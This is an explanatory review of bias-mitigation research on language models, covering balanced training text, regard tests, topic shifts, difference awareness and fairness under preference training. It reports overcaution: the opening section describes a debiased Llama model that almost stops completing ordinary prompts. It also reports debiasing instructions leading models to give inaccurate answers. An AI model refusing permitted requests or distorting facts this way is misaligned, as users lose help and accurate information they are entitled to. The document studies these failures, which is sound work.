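A model can become much less useful without losing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The judge model that rated Llama-3.1-8B's open-ended completions for stereotyping also scored them from 0 to 2 for refusing or deflecting. The average was 0.10 both before and after training, so training did not make the model evasive. When Raj and colleagues also had the trained model revise its answers, the refusal score rose to 1.94, and the score for respectful, specific content fell from 1.66 to 0.14. With both training and revision, the model almost stopped completing the sentences but kept its accuracy on the reasoning questions.

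Raj and colleagues treat preserved reasoning as indirect evidence that their method does more than suppress output. The combined method's refusals count against this interpretation, since a model can answer science questions correctly and still refuse to finish a sentence about a person.

### Designing a fair test

A test of fluency needs the same control as a test of bias, namely a copy of the model trained on an equal amount of unbalanced text. If *Q* is any measure of quality, then

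*Q*(balanced) − *Q*(original) = [*Q*(control) − *Q*(original)] + [*Q*(balanced) − *Q*(control)]

The first bracket is the cost of further training, and the second is the cost of balancing.

All three models should continue the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of the variation due to prompt difficulty. The set should include ordinary prompts unrelated to social groups, because forgetting can affect any subject.

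Each difference should be reported with a confidence interval. One way to calculate the interval is to draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recalculate the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Raj and colleagues did this 5,000 times for their bias scores. For perplexity, the calculation should use logarithms so that one text with an extreme value does not dominate the average.

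Such an interval reflects variation from the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. Gupta and colleagues evaluated each model five times, whereas Gira and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and published the averages. Repeating the training of a large model takes a lot of compute, but two or three runs would at least show whether the result is stable.

Held-out perplexity is more informative if developers calculate it separately for gendered words and for the rest of the text. A rise only on the gendered words may reflect the intended balance, but a rise on the rest means the model has become worse at predicting language in general.

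Human raters should not know which model wrote a text, and they should rate grammar, sense and fit with the prompt separately. If ratings vary as much as they did for GPT-2 small, a study needs about 190 texts from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.3 points on the six-point scale. It needs that many for each group to detect such a drop in one group alone. An average over all groups could hide a drop that affects only texts about women, for example.

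## Changes of topic and loss of accurate differences

A retrained model that writes fluently can produce less negative text about every group just by changing the subject. Text about crime tends to lower regard for the people in it more often than text about painting does. A model that writes less about crime and more about painting will therefore score better, even if its remaining texts about crime are as harsh and unequal as before.

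### Topics under mitigation triggers

Sheng and colleagues saw the topic change with a mitigation trigger for Black and White people, which contained "Leica", a camera brand, and "natureconservancy". With the trigger before the prompt, many of GPT-2's most frequent words for both groups concerned photography and nature. One text described a Black person as known for "their love of nature". The trigger for DialoGPT began with "MIT", and when asked what Shanice was known for, the model replied that she was a professor at MIT. Without the trigger, it had replied "Fighting people?".

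Bias-inducing triggers also steer the topic. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes continued a mitigation trigger and ignored the prompt about an occupation. Sheng and colleagues reported regard for all topics combined, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the change of topic.

An early change during decoding can also redirect the rest of a text. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021) describes a method that corrects sensitive tokens during generation. Once the method had corrected the first sensitive token, the rest of the text was much less biased, even without further correction.

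### Topics after training on swapped text

Unlike a trigger, training could permanently change the topics a model tends to write about. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers trained small dialogue models on conversations from Twitter or Reddit, with and without gender-swapped copies. They gave each model 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gender words, and counted words about careers and family in the replies.

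| Replies | Original model: men / women | With swapped copies: men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, career words per 10,000 replies | 136 / 19 | 0.7 / 1.7 |
| Twitter, family words per 10,000 replies | 317 / 1,499 | 38 / 51 |
| Twitter, offensive replies | 17.5% / 22.3% | 30.8% / 32.1% |
| Reddit, career words per 10,000 replies | 2,020 / 1,380 | 3,210 / 7,970 |
| Reddit, family words per 10,000 replies | 3.7 / 7.7 | 1.7 / 20.7 |
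| Reddit, offensive replies | 21.3% / 27.3% | 38.3% / 52.9% |

On the Twitter data, the gender gap in career words disappeared because the model almost stopped mentioning careers. In 30,000 replies to messages about men, career words fell from about 408 to 2. Family words also became rare. In the two published examples, the model gave the same reply to both versions of the message, and the researchers call one of these replies dull. The gap in offensive replies narrowed from 4.8 points to 1.3, but only because offensive replies became more common for both genders.

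The Reddit model changed in the other direction, using more career words than before, especially in replies about women. The gap in offensive replies also grew, from 6.0 to 14.6 points. Training on swapped text evidently does not change topics in a predictable direction.

The study used recurrent networks, an older and weaker design than GPT-2, and reports one model for each condition. A large pretrained model might keep its range of topics better. Swapping may not be the cause, since the study's own method also cut career words on the Twitter data without using swapped copies, to 6 per 10,000 replies about men and 4 per 10,000 about women.

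In *Nice Try, Kiddo* (2020), researchers tried to reduce personal attacks in DialoGPT's replies to tweets by fine-tuning it on a few thousand exchanges about working from home, a subject that provokes few attacks. Attacks became less common even in replies about Black Lives Matter and MeToo. Human raters scored the relevance of the replies at 3.6 out of 5, up from 3.1 for the original model, although coherence fell from 4.3 to 4.0. The fine-tuned model evidently did not turn every conversation to working from home. However, the training text was not balanced between groups, and the raters judged only 100 replies from each model.

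### Splitting a change in regard into two parts

If each text has a topic label as well as a regard label, a simple calculation can separate the change in regard due to new topics from the change due to how groups are portrayed within the same topic. Demographers use the same method, called the Kitagawa decomposition, to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

Let *s*ₖ be the share of texts on topic *k* and *n*ₖ the share of those texts that are negative. The overall negative share is the sum of *s*ₖ × *n*ₖ over all topics. With "old" and "new" for the model before and after training, the change in the negative share is

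Σ (*s*ₖ new − *s*ₖ old) × *n*ₖ old + Σ *s*ₖ new × (*n*ₖ new − *n*ₖ old)

The first sum is the part due to new topic shares, and the second is the part due to new treatment within topics.

Suppose half of the original model's texts are about crime and half are about art, and that 60 per cent of the crime texts and 10 per cent of the art texts are negative. The overall negative share is 30 + 5 = 35 per cent. After training, one fifth of the texts are about crime and four fifths are about art, so the overall share falls to 12 + 8 = 20 per cent. The whole 15-point improvement comes from the change of topic, because the negative share within each topic stayed the same.

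A change of topic can also narrow the gap between groups. For example, a model might treat group A worse than group B in texts about crime but treat both groups equally in texts about art.

| | Negative text about A | Negative text about B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about crime | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Texts about art | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| All texts, half about crime | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
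| All texts, one fifth about crime | 22% | 18% | 4 points |

The overall gap falls from 10 points to 4, but it is still 20 points when users ask for a story about crime.

The split depends on which model supplies the reference weights. Suppose that in the first example the negative share of texts about crime also falls, from 60 to 40 per cent. The overall share is then 8 + 8 = 16 per cent, a drop of 19 points. The formula above attributes 15 points to topic and 4 to treatment. An equally valid version, which multiplies the change in topic shares by the new negative rates and the change in treatment by the old topic shares, attributes 9 points to topic and 10 to treatment. The versions differ by 6 points because the model writes about crime both less often and less harshly, and those points result from the two changes together. Averaging the versions gives 12 points for topic and 7 for treatment.

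Fixed weights, such as the mix of topics that users ask about, are usually the most useful for a developer, who should apply the same weights to every group. With half the weight on crime and half on art, the negative share in this example falls from 35 to 25 per cent, and a change of topic cannot cause that drop.

Some limits of the calculation remain whatever weights are chosen. If the new model writes about photography and the old one never did, there is no old negative rate to compare for that topic. The result also depends on the number of topics. If a model stops describing people as thieves and starts describing them as victims of theft, the change counts as better treatment under a single "crime" heading, but as a change of topic if thieves and victims have separate headings. Rates are also noisy for topics with few texts. With 200 texts about crime, a negative share of 60 per cent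 is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

A drop in measured bias can be a real improvement even when it comes from a change of topic. If a model writes about crime more often when the prompt mentions a Black person, that difference is a bias, and training should remove it. It is more worrying when a topic disappears for every group, because the model may have stopped writing about the subject without becoming fairer about it.

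No published study appears to have split a change in regard this way after training on balanced text.

### Detecting a change of topic

The simplest check compares how often words appear before and after training. Sheng and colleagues looked at the 28 most frequent words for each group, after removing common words such as "the". This reveals large shifts quickly but misses changes in less frequent words. Counting words from fixed lists, such as career and family words, misses any topic the researchers didn't think of. Word counts also don't separate a text's topic from its opinion of the group, since "criminal" indicates both a subject and a low opinion.

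A topic model sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) used one to test whether topic explained a difference in sentiment between text about a speaker's own group and text about other groups. The researchers added each sentence's topic to a regression for 51 language models, and the differences remained largely the same. They had also tried BERTopic, a tool based on a neural network, but it gave very poor results, probably because the texts were as short as those in regard tests. A topic model may also treat words that name social groups as evidence of topic, so researchers should remove them first.

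Topic shares can then be reduced to a single distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |*s*ₖ new − *s*ₖ old|

In the crime and art example, the distance is 0.3, so 30 per cent of the texts would have to change topic to restore the old mix. A shift from crime to fraud counts as much as a shift from crime to gardening. Chance also produces a distance above zero between two samples from the same model. With ten equally common topics and 200 texts in each sample, that distance is about 0.12, so the comparison needs a baseline from two runs of the original model.

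*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* instead measures how much next-token probabilities change across the whole vocabulary. This needs no topic labels, but it doesn't separate intended changes from harmful ones. The paper also describes a trade-off in its own method, in which removing more information about bias also removes more information about the context.

Human ratings of relevance detect continuations that ignore the prompt. *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (2024) had two annotators judge 100 texts from before and after fine-tuning against bias. The number of relevant texts rose from 31 to 50, while the number of fluent texts fell from 39 to 35. The gain in relevance is probably too large to be chance, though half the texts were still irrelevant. Raters also disagree about relevance. In *Nice Try, Kiddo*, the correlation between raters was only 0.46,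 so the gap of 0.1 points between DialoGPT with and without a trigger is little evidence of a real difference.

Relevance is a poor test for the usual regard prompts because almost any continuation of "The woman was known for" is relevant, including one about a love of nature. A model could write about photography in every continuation and still get the highest relevance score.

Automatic measures of relevance compare the output with a reference text. Haq and Saldías measured how close each reply was in meaning to the original Wikipedia sentence. Replies to prompts in African American or Singaporean English were slightly closer to Wikipedia than replies to prompts in standard English, and they were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Less negative text can therefore be less faithful. However, this measure gives lower scores to good continuations that differ from the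 one on Wikipedia.

A language model can also act as the judge. *BEADs* (2024) used model-based scores for content retention, faithfulness and relevancy to test models that rewrite biased sentences, and all three scores were higher after fine-tuning than with a few examples in the prompt. One of its training pairs turns "She lacks the aggressive approach needed for effective leadership" into a sentence about a "candidate" whose style lacks the required assertiveness. The rewrite keeps the criticism but drops the candidate's gender, and the scores would not reflect this loss if the judge didn't count gender as content.

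Diversity measures can show that a model is repeating a few safe replies. A common one divides the number of different words or phrases by the total number. A model that answers every message identically would score poorly, but the measure doesn't detect changes of topic, so a thousand varied sentences about photography would score well whatever the prompts were about.

Since each measure misses something, the safest approach is to fix the topic in the prompt. If a developer asks the old and new models for texts about crime and measures regard only in the texts that stay on that subject, a change of topic cannot explain the result. The developer also needs to report the share of texts that stray from the subject.

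### Differences that are accurate or relevant

Balanced text can also make a model too even-handed. Some differences between groups are facts, and a model that loses them becomes less accurate.

Medicine has many examples of accurate differences that can be lost. Two-sided swapping adds a sentence about a pregnant man for every sentence about a pregnant woman. One method that Gupta and colleagues tried for adjusting a teacher model has a similar effect, because it averages the log probabilities for the two genders. If "pregnant" has a probability of 1 per cent after "She is" and 0.01 per cent after "He is", the average corresponds to 0.1 per cent for both before rescaling, which makes the word ten times less likely for women and ten times more likely for men.

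Swapping the groups in a sentence about who could vote in 1900 makes it historically false. Swapping can also change what a sentence implies. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. Replacing "women" with "men" makes that kind of implication much weaker.

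Generated text can also lose mentions of a group's own experience. Text about gay people may mention discrimination against them. Such mentions usually count as neutral in regard, so a model's score on a regard test would not fall if it stopped producing them. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could cause such a loss deliberately by removing all mention of a group from the training text, to produce a model that generates text as if the group did not exist.

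Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, propose equalising predictions only for sentences in which the groups are interchangeable. They swap the group in a sentence and use a language model to compare how likely the versions are. If the likelihoods are similar, they train the classifier to treat the versions alike. This improved fairness scores without making the classifier worse at detecting hate speech. If the method were used to filter balanced training text, however, it could reject sentences about a female carpenter as well as those about a pregnant man, because a biased language model may give both a low likelihood.

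### Treating groups alike or recognising differences

The argument for treating groups alike is strong for prompts such as "The woman was described as". The prompt gives no reason to think less of this woman, and a group average does not describe individual members. Equal treatment is also easy to test, because a researcher only has to change the group and see whether the output changes. Once developers allow exceptions, someone has to decide which differences are legitimate, and mistakes will often hurt the groups that already suffer most from stereotypes.

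Wang and colleagues argue that models should recognise differences between groups because the correct answers to some questions depend on the group. For example, the American military draft applies to men and not to women. They add that the same words can harm some groups more than others, as when someone calls a Muslim a terrorist, and that ignoring groups can leave the effects of past discrimination in place. They call a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should "difference awareness". They found that 32 of the 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed reward models that ignore differences.

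To measure this ability, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions have an answer that singles out a group and half require equal treatment. Let *a* be the number of questions of the first kind that a model answers correctly, and *w* the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

DiffAware = *a* / 1,000

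CtxtAware = *a* / (*a* + *w*)

DiffAware falls when a model overlooks real differences between groups, and CtxtAware falls when it invents them. Random guessing scores one third on both. Suppose a model recognises 600 of 1,000 real differences (*a* = 600) and wrongly singles out a group 200 times (*w* = 200). It scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. If an instruction to be fair reduces *a* to 300 and *w* to 50, the scores become 0.30 and 0.86. The model now wrongly singles out groups less often, but it also misses half of the real differences it used to recognise.

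Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

The researchers also added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was after the instructions were added. The main exception was a set of questions about asylum, perhaps because the instructions made the models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Instructions that encouraged the models to recognise differences raised DiffAware, mostly on questions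 about values, and generally lowered CtxtAware.

Scores fell much more on questions about values than on questions of fact. One set of values questions is based on the view that employers should make extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, and another on the view that assumptions matching a stereotype do more harm than other assumptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about both, so a low score on these questions may reflect different values rather than a lack of knowledge, which makes these falls easier to defend than the smaller ones on factual questions.

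These results come from instructions, so they don't show what training on balanced text would do. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase differences, since both scores were higher in the instruction-tuned versions of five models than in their base versions. But when Demir and colleagues rewarded equal answers only on prompts where the group was irrelevant, a model trained with their best method still answered fewer difference questions correctly than one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

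Regard tests cannot detect the loss of accurate differences between groups. Wang and colleagues consider prompts such as "The woman worked as" too underspecified for this purpose, because they don't indicate whether the text should describe the world as it is or as it should be. A developer who trains a model on balanced text therefore needs to ask it a separate set of factual questions with known answers before and after training.

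### Three hard prompts

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues told Claude to avoid gender stereotypes and asked it, "Can the army require John to do more push ups than Mary?" Claude replied that basic fitness requirements were now gender-neutral, which they describe as legally inaccurate. A strict rule of equal treatment produces this error, but a person can sensibly defend equal treatment without accepting it. The correct answer reports a rule that mentions sex, and implies nothing about how strong Mary is. Training text that states such a rule will also become wrong when the rule changes. Wang and colleagues' legal questions reflect American law at the end of 2024.

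When asked for actors to play the last emperor of China, again with a request to avoid stereotypes, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed, none of whom is of Chinese descent. The two views do conflict here. Someone who believes that any actor may play any role could defend the list, while someone who thinks the emperor's ethnicity matters to the casting would call it absurd. The most useful answer would probably name actors of Chinese descent first, because the user asked about a specific historical person and avoiding stereotypes does not require ignoring his ethnicity. It would leave less conventional casting to the user.

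The third prompt comes from Demir and colleagues, who asked a model how to reach a long-term savings goal, once as a white person and once as a black person. They had trained this model to predict similar next tokens for both versions. The reply to the white user included the claim that race has "no statistical correlation with financial success". The reply to the black user stated that the median Black household's assets are 27 per cent below the national median, and recommended Black-led financial institutions.

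Both users should get the same advice, because budgeting and paying off debt work the same way for everyone and neither user asked about race. But the first reply denies a real wealth gap between racial groups, and the second reply contradicts it. Balanced training text on this topic should keep the advice the same without teaching the model that the gap does not exist.

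## Transfer to other groups, other tests and current chat models

Balanced training text names particular groups, and researchers usually test the trained model on those same groups with one or two kinds of test. People who use chat models mention other groups and ask for other things. Chat models have also usually gone through further training that most studies of data augmentation leave out.

### Groups left out of training

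Zhao and colleagues trained versions of DialoGPT on some groups and tested them on others. They held out Native Hawaiians and American Indians for race, Muslims and atheists for religion, and asexual people for sexual orientation. They trained some versions on only two groups, such as Black and White people, and others on three or four. The test again compared how well each version predicted Reddit comments that differed only in the group mentioned.

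In the table, F covers all the groups, including those in the training text. The *t*-value compares only the two held-out groups, and its sign shows which had the higher perplexity.

| Training | Race: F / *t* | Religion: F / *t* | Sexual orientation: F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.54 / 1.68 | 4.28 / −4.09 | 0.83 |
| Swapping two groups | 2.21 / 1.56 | 3.44 / −2.70 | 0.78 |
| Swapping three or four groups | 1.02 / −0.85 | 1.41 / −2.02 | 0.43 |
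| Penalty for unequal probabilities, two groups | 9.20 / 9.62 | 5.06 / −5.42 | 9.06 |
| The same penalty, three or four groups | 3.24 / 0.22 | 3.17 / −4.24 | 0.39 |

With six groups, F exceeds about 2.2 by chance only one time in twenty, so the original model clearly treated races and religions differently. Swapping among four groups brought both figures well below that level. However, the training text included four of the six groups in the calculation, so F could have fallen a good deal without any transfer to the other two.

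The *t*-values are better evidence because they involve only held-out groups. Swapping among four groups roughly halved the size of the *t*-values for both race and religion. The result for religion is stronger evidence because the initial difference was large. But a model could pass this test by assigning equal probability to insults about Muslims and atheists, and a lower probability to insults about Christians. Training on more groups also meant training on more text, which may account for part of its advantage.

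Correcting a gap between two groups can increase bias for other groups. When the penalty covered only Black and White people, F for race doubled and the *t*-value for the two held-out groups rose from 1.68 to 9.62. Zhao and colleagues suggest that equalising the probabilities of two group words may widen the differences among the rest.

Raj and colleagues tested whether debiasing transfers more widely, from one type of bias to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples about gender alone, which reduced other types of bias by up to 14.8 per cent. (The paper also calls this figure percentage points, but describes the calculation as a reduction relative to the original model.) With a reduction of that size, a model that started 10 points from the ideal score would end about 8.5 points from it. Their worked corrections demonstrate a procedure that could apply to any group, whereas sentences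 with "he" changed to "she" do not, so the result is weak evidence that training on swapped text would transfer.

### Fairer text and unchanged classifiers

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the models that wrote about women and men more equally were also fairer on two other tests. One, similar to SEAT, looked at the models' embeddings. For a word *w*, let

*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to male words − average similarity of *w* to female words

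The effect size for careers and families is then

*d* = (average *s* of career words − average *s* of family words) / standard deviation of *s*

An effect size of zero means no association with gender, and one above 0.5 counts as medium. Because a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it, the test repeats the calculation with many sentences and pools the results.

For the other test, Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each model to guess which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between men and women. If the classifier recognises 75 of 100 male surgeons but 65 of 100 female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. The table gives the average gap over all professions, next to the earlier score for gender balance in generated text (equitability, where 1 is ideal).

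| Model | Equitability | Career / family | Maths / arts | Science / arts | Biography gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original | 0.561 | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 | 0.106 |
| GPT-2 small, swapped copies | 0.821 | 0.218 | 0.162 | 0.752 | 0.103 |
| GPT-2 small, both corrections | 0.884 | 0.293 | 0.325 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| Six-layer student, no correction | 0.492 | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.100 |
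| Six-layer student, swapped copies | 0.748 | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
| Six-layer student, both corrections | 0.901 | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.102 |

The student model with both corrections generated the most balanced text of the six, but its scores on all three embedding tests were further from zero than the uncorrected student's. In GPT-2 small, training on swapped copies raised the science and arts score from almost zero to 0.75. The biography gap stayed close to 0.10 regardless of the training.

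Gupta and colleagues did reduce that gap, to 0.066, with the much simpler step of deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies before training the classifier. Accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent.

### Why the tests disagree

A model that writes about women and men equally often still has to represent each person's gender to choose between "her" and "his" in the next sentence. An embedding test detects that information whether or not it affects which profession the model gives the person. Training on swapped text changes the model's predictions, but the loss doesn't require "science" to be equally similar to "he" and "she".

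The classifier is also trained, and its training biographies have imbalances of their own. Suppose that among biographies that could describe either a nurse or a surgeon, 80 per cent of the women are nurses and 80 per cent of the men are surgeons. The classifier will make fewer mistakes overall if it uses gender, but it will then mislabel many female surgeons. It learns the association from the biographies and needs only the person's gender from the language model. This would explain why deleting gendered words helped when retraining the language model did not. Other clues to gender remain in the text, which may be why the gap did not close.

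Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in 2021 that bias in an older kind of embedding poorly predicted bias in the systems built on it. A developer who has balanced a model's descriptions of people therefore still has to test a CV-screening tool built on the same model for bias.

### Training on human preferences

GPT-2 learned only to predict text. Developers of chat models add a stage in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way those people would. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the usual loss for the reward model is

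−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters, so nothing keeps scores for different prompts on the same scale.

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues published the most direct evidence on how this stage changes a model's treatment of different groups. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. The resulting model treated the groups almost identically but was not very helpful.

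Demir and colleagues' collection has 2,582 matched pairs of prompts, of which 1,636 compare black and white people and 946 compare women and men. One language model wrote the pairs and another labelled them, following rules the researchers had developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the group should make no difference to the answer. In 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, it should make a difference. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either is acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute these labels.

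The main experiment used only pairs in which the group should not matter. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received

(its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Answers with a positive result became more likely. The calculation never compares the answers to the two versions of a prompt.

After 1,000 steps of this ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored much better on helpfulness. But of the five models trained in different ways, it had the widest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Its free-text answers also got the lowest ratings on all four criteria: the substance of the advice, the ability the answer assumed the person had, its tone, and unrequested remarks about race or gender.

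### A reward for tailored answers

Part of the cause was that the reward model scored answers higher when the prompt was white or male. Demir and colleagues measured this by scoring answers that contained no group words under both versions of their prompts. On average, answers scored 0.243 points higher under the white version and 0.236 points higher under the male version. The white version scored higher in 69.0 per cent of comparisons and the male version in 73.8 per cent.

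This general preference does not affect the calculation above. If every answer to the white version gains 0.24 points, the average does too, and the two gains cancel.

Answers also get a smaller bonus, which does not cancel, when they are scored under the prompt they were written for. Being scored under the white version raised answers written for that version by 0.331 points, but raised answers written for the black version by only 0.153. The bonus is half the difference, about 0.09 points. For gender, it was about 0.15 points. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the model for adapting its answers to the person's race or gender, even when the question has nothing to do with either.

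### Comparing answers under the same prompt

The basic version of Demir and colleagues' method, which equalises the average rewards for the two prompts, can correct a gap in quality that does not exist. Suppose the answers for a woman average 5.00 points and the answers for a man 5.24. If the reward model adds 0.24 points to anything written for a man, the answers are equally good, and equalising the rewards would make the man's answers worse or the woman's better for no reason.

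The version that scores both sets of answers under the same prompt avoids this, and it was the most successful in the study. Let *y* be the answers to prompt *x*, *y*′ the answers to its counterpart *x*′, and τ a program that swaps the group words in an answer. The method reduces

½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])²

where E is the average over answers. If *x* mentions a woman, the first half compares the answers she received with the man's answers, reworded to refer to a woman. Any points that the reward model adds or removes because the prompt mentions a woman affect both averages and cancel. The second half does the same under the man's prompt.

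Demir and colleagues added this correction to the ordinary reward, so training still rewarded good answers. Doubling the correction's weight from the chosen value of 0.1 narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions further but lowered helpfulness and the ratings of free text.

At the chosen weight, the method was about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning on 725 prompts that mention no people, and its free-text answers got the highest ratings of the five models. Some tailoring remained, since under each group's own prompt, the answers written for that group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the reworded answers for the other group. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a larger gap for all four groups.

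All four corrections the study tried slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. In a second experiment, Demir and colleagues added prompts in which the group should matter and applied the correction only where it should not. Free-text answers were again more even than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended just as large.

The study used one small model and one reward model, and the effect might be larger or smaller with a different reward model. The swapping program leaves names and indirect clues unchanged.

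### How researchers compare open-ended answers

Regard classifiers work on short descriptions of people and are little help with advice about savings or a cover letter. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study from OpenAI, instead uses a language model as the judge. "First-person" fairness means fairness towards the user rather than the people described in the text. Some chatbots store users' names, which often suggest a gender or race, so the researchers compared replies to the same request under different names. They used the judge model to identify differences between replies that reflected a harmful stereotype, then calculated how often these occurred in each kind of task. Human raters largely agreed with the judge about gender, but less so about race.

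In a paired comparison, two replies will differ even if the name stays the same, because sampling is random, and some of the differences will match a stereotype by chance. A fair estimate of bias therefore needs many pairs and a baseline, such as the rate at which differences go against the stereotype.

Demir and colleagues object that the OpenAI method uses the same question for every task, whether or not a difference between groups would be appropriate. Their own judges apply separate criteria to pairs where the group should matter and to pairs where it should not. But each judge is given only one answer and has to infer how it would read for the other group. If a man receives ten useful suggestions and a woman five, each answer may look fair on its own.

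The judges are also noisy. On pairs where the group should not matter, three judge models gave identical scores 81 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Averages over hundreds of pairs are more reliable than any single rating.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

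Demir and colleagues also ran part of the multiple-choice test BBQ. Every trained model, including the one with ordinary reinforcement learning, was more accurate and less biased on these questions than the starting model. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model fairer, even though its free-text answers became less equal.

For example, the model trained with the correction that matches next-token predictions, which produced the unequal replies about savings, did well on multiple-choice tests. But when asked about the role of a "male change management executive", it mostly described the job in general terms and said that gender did not matter. For a female executive, it made promoting gender inclusion a central part of the job and credited women with better listening skills and stronger empathy. The judges gave this pair of replies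 27 points out of 100, although the average difference between the two sets of next-token predictions was close to zero.

Small differences accumulate over a long answer. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance at each token of starting a remark about gender when the prompt mentions a woman, and no chance when it mentions a man. A test with one-token answers would show a difference in one answer out of 200 on average. In an answer of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one such remark is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78 per cent. Each remark also becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so it can change the rest of the answer.

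### Balanced data before preference training

Demir and colleagues started from a model that treated the groups about as equally as one could hope for from balanced training. Reinforcement learning still increased the differences between groups, despite a small penalty for departing from the starting model. If balanced text has its effect before this stage, the later training may undo it, but this is an inference because their starting model was not trained on balanced text.

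By contrast, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* found that bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. Both results can be right. OpenAI measured harmful stereotypes linked to users' names, whereas Demir and colleagues measured any unwarranted difference after an explicit mention of race or gender. OpenAI's models also had room to improve, while a model that begins with almost no difference between groups can only get worse. A reward that penalises stereotypes will also have a different effect from one that favours tailored answers, so whether preference training preserves the benefits of balanced text probably depends on the reward.

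That makes the preference data a natural place to apply the same idea. For each comparison in which the group should not matter, a developer could add a copy with the group swapped in the prompt and in both answers, and keep the same answer as the preferred one. The reward model would then have a reason to satisfy

*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ≈ *r*(*x*′, τ(*y*⁺)) − *r*(*x*′, τ(*y*⁻))

This would work against the bonus for tailored answers. It would not remove any general preference for white or male prompts, but that preference cancels out during reinforcement learning anyway. Demir and colleagues did not test this because they kept their reward model fixed.

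Another option is to train on balanced text last. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already gone through chat training, so no later stage could undo the effect. But their fine-tuning did not use balanced text and achieved little on its own, so the best order is still unknown. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers understand little about how choices early in development affect fairness in use, and recommends that the companies that build models study this or release enough information for others to do so.

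### What laboratories test

At least one laboratory routinely tests its models with paired comparisons. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its bias section. This evaluation is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test because it examines whole replies to requests.

It also measures something different from regard. A chatbot could give every user the same help, whatever their name, and still portray Black characters less favourably than White ones in the stories it writes. A developer who trains a chat model on balanced descriptions of people would also need to test how the model describes people, using prompts that mention the groups and ask for the kinds of text users request.
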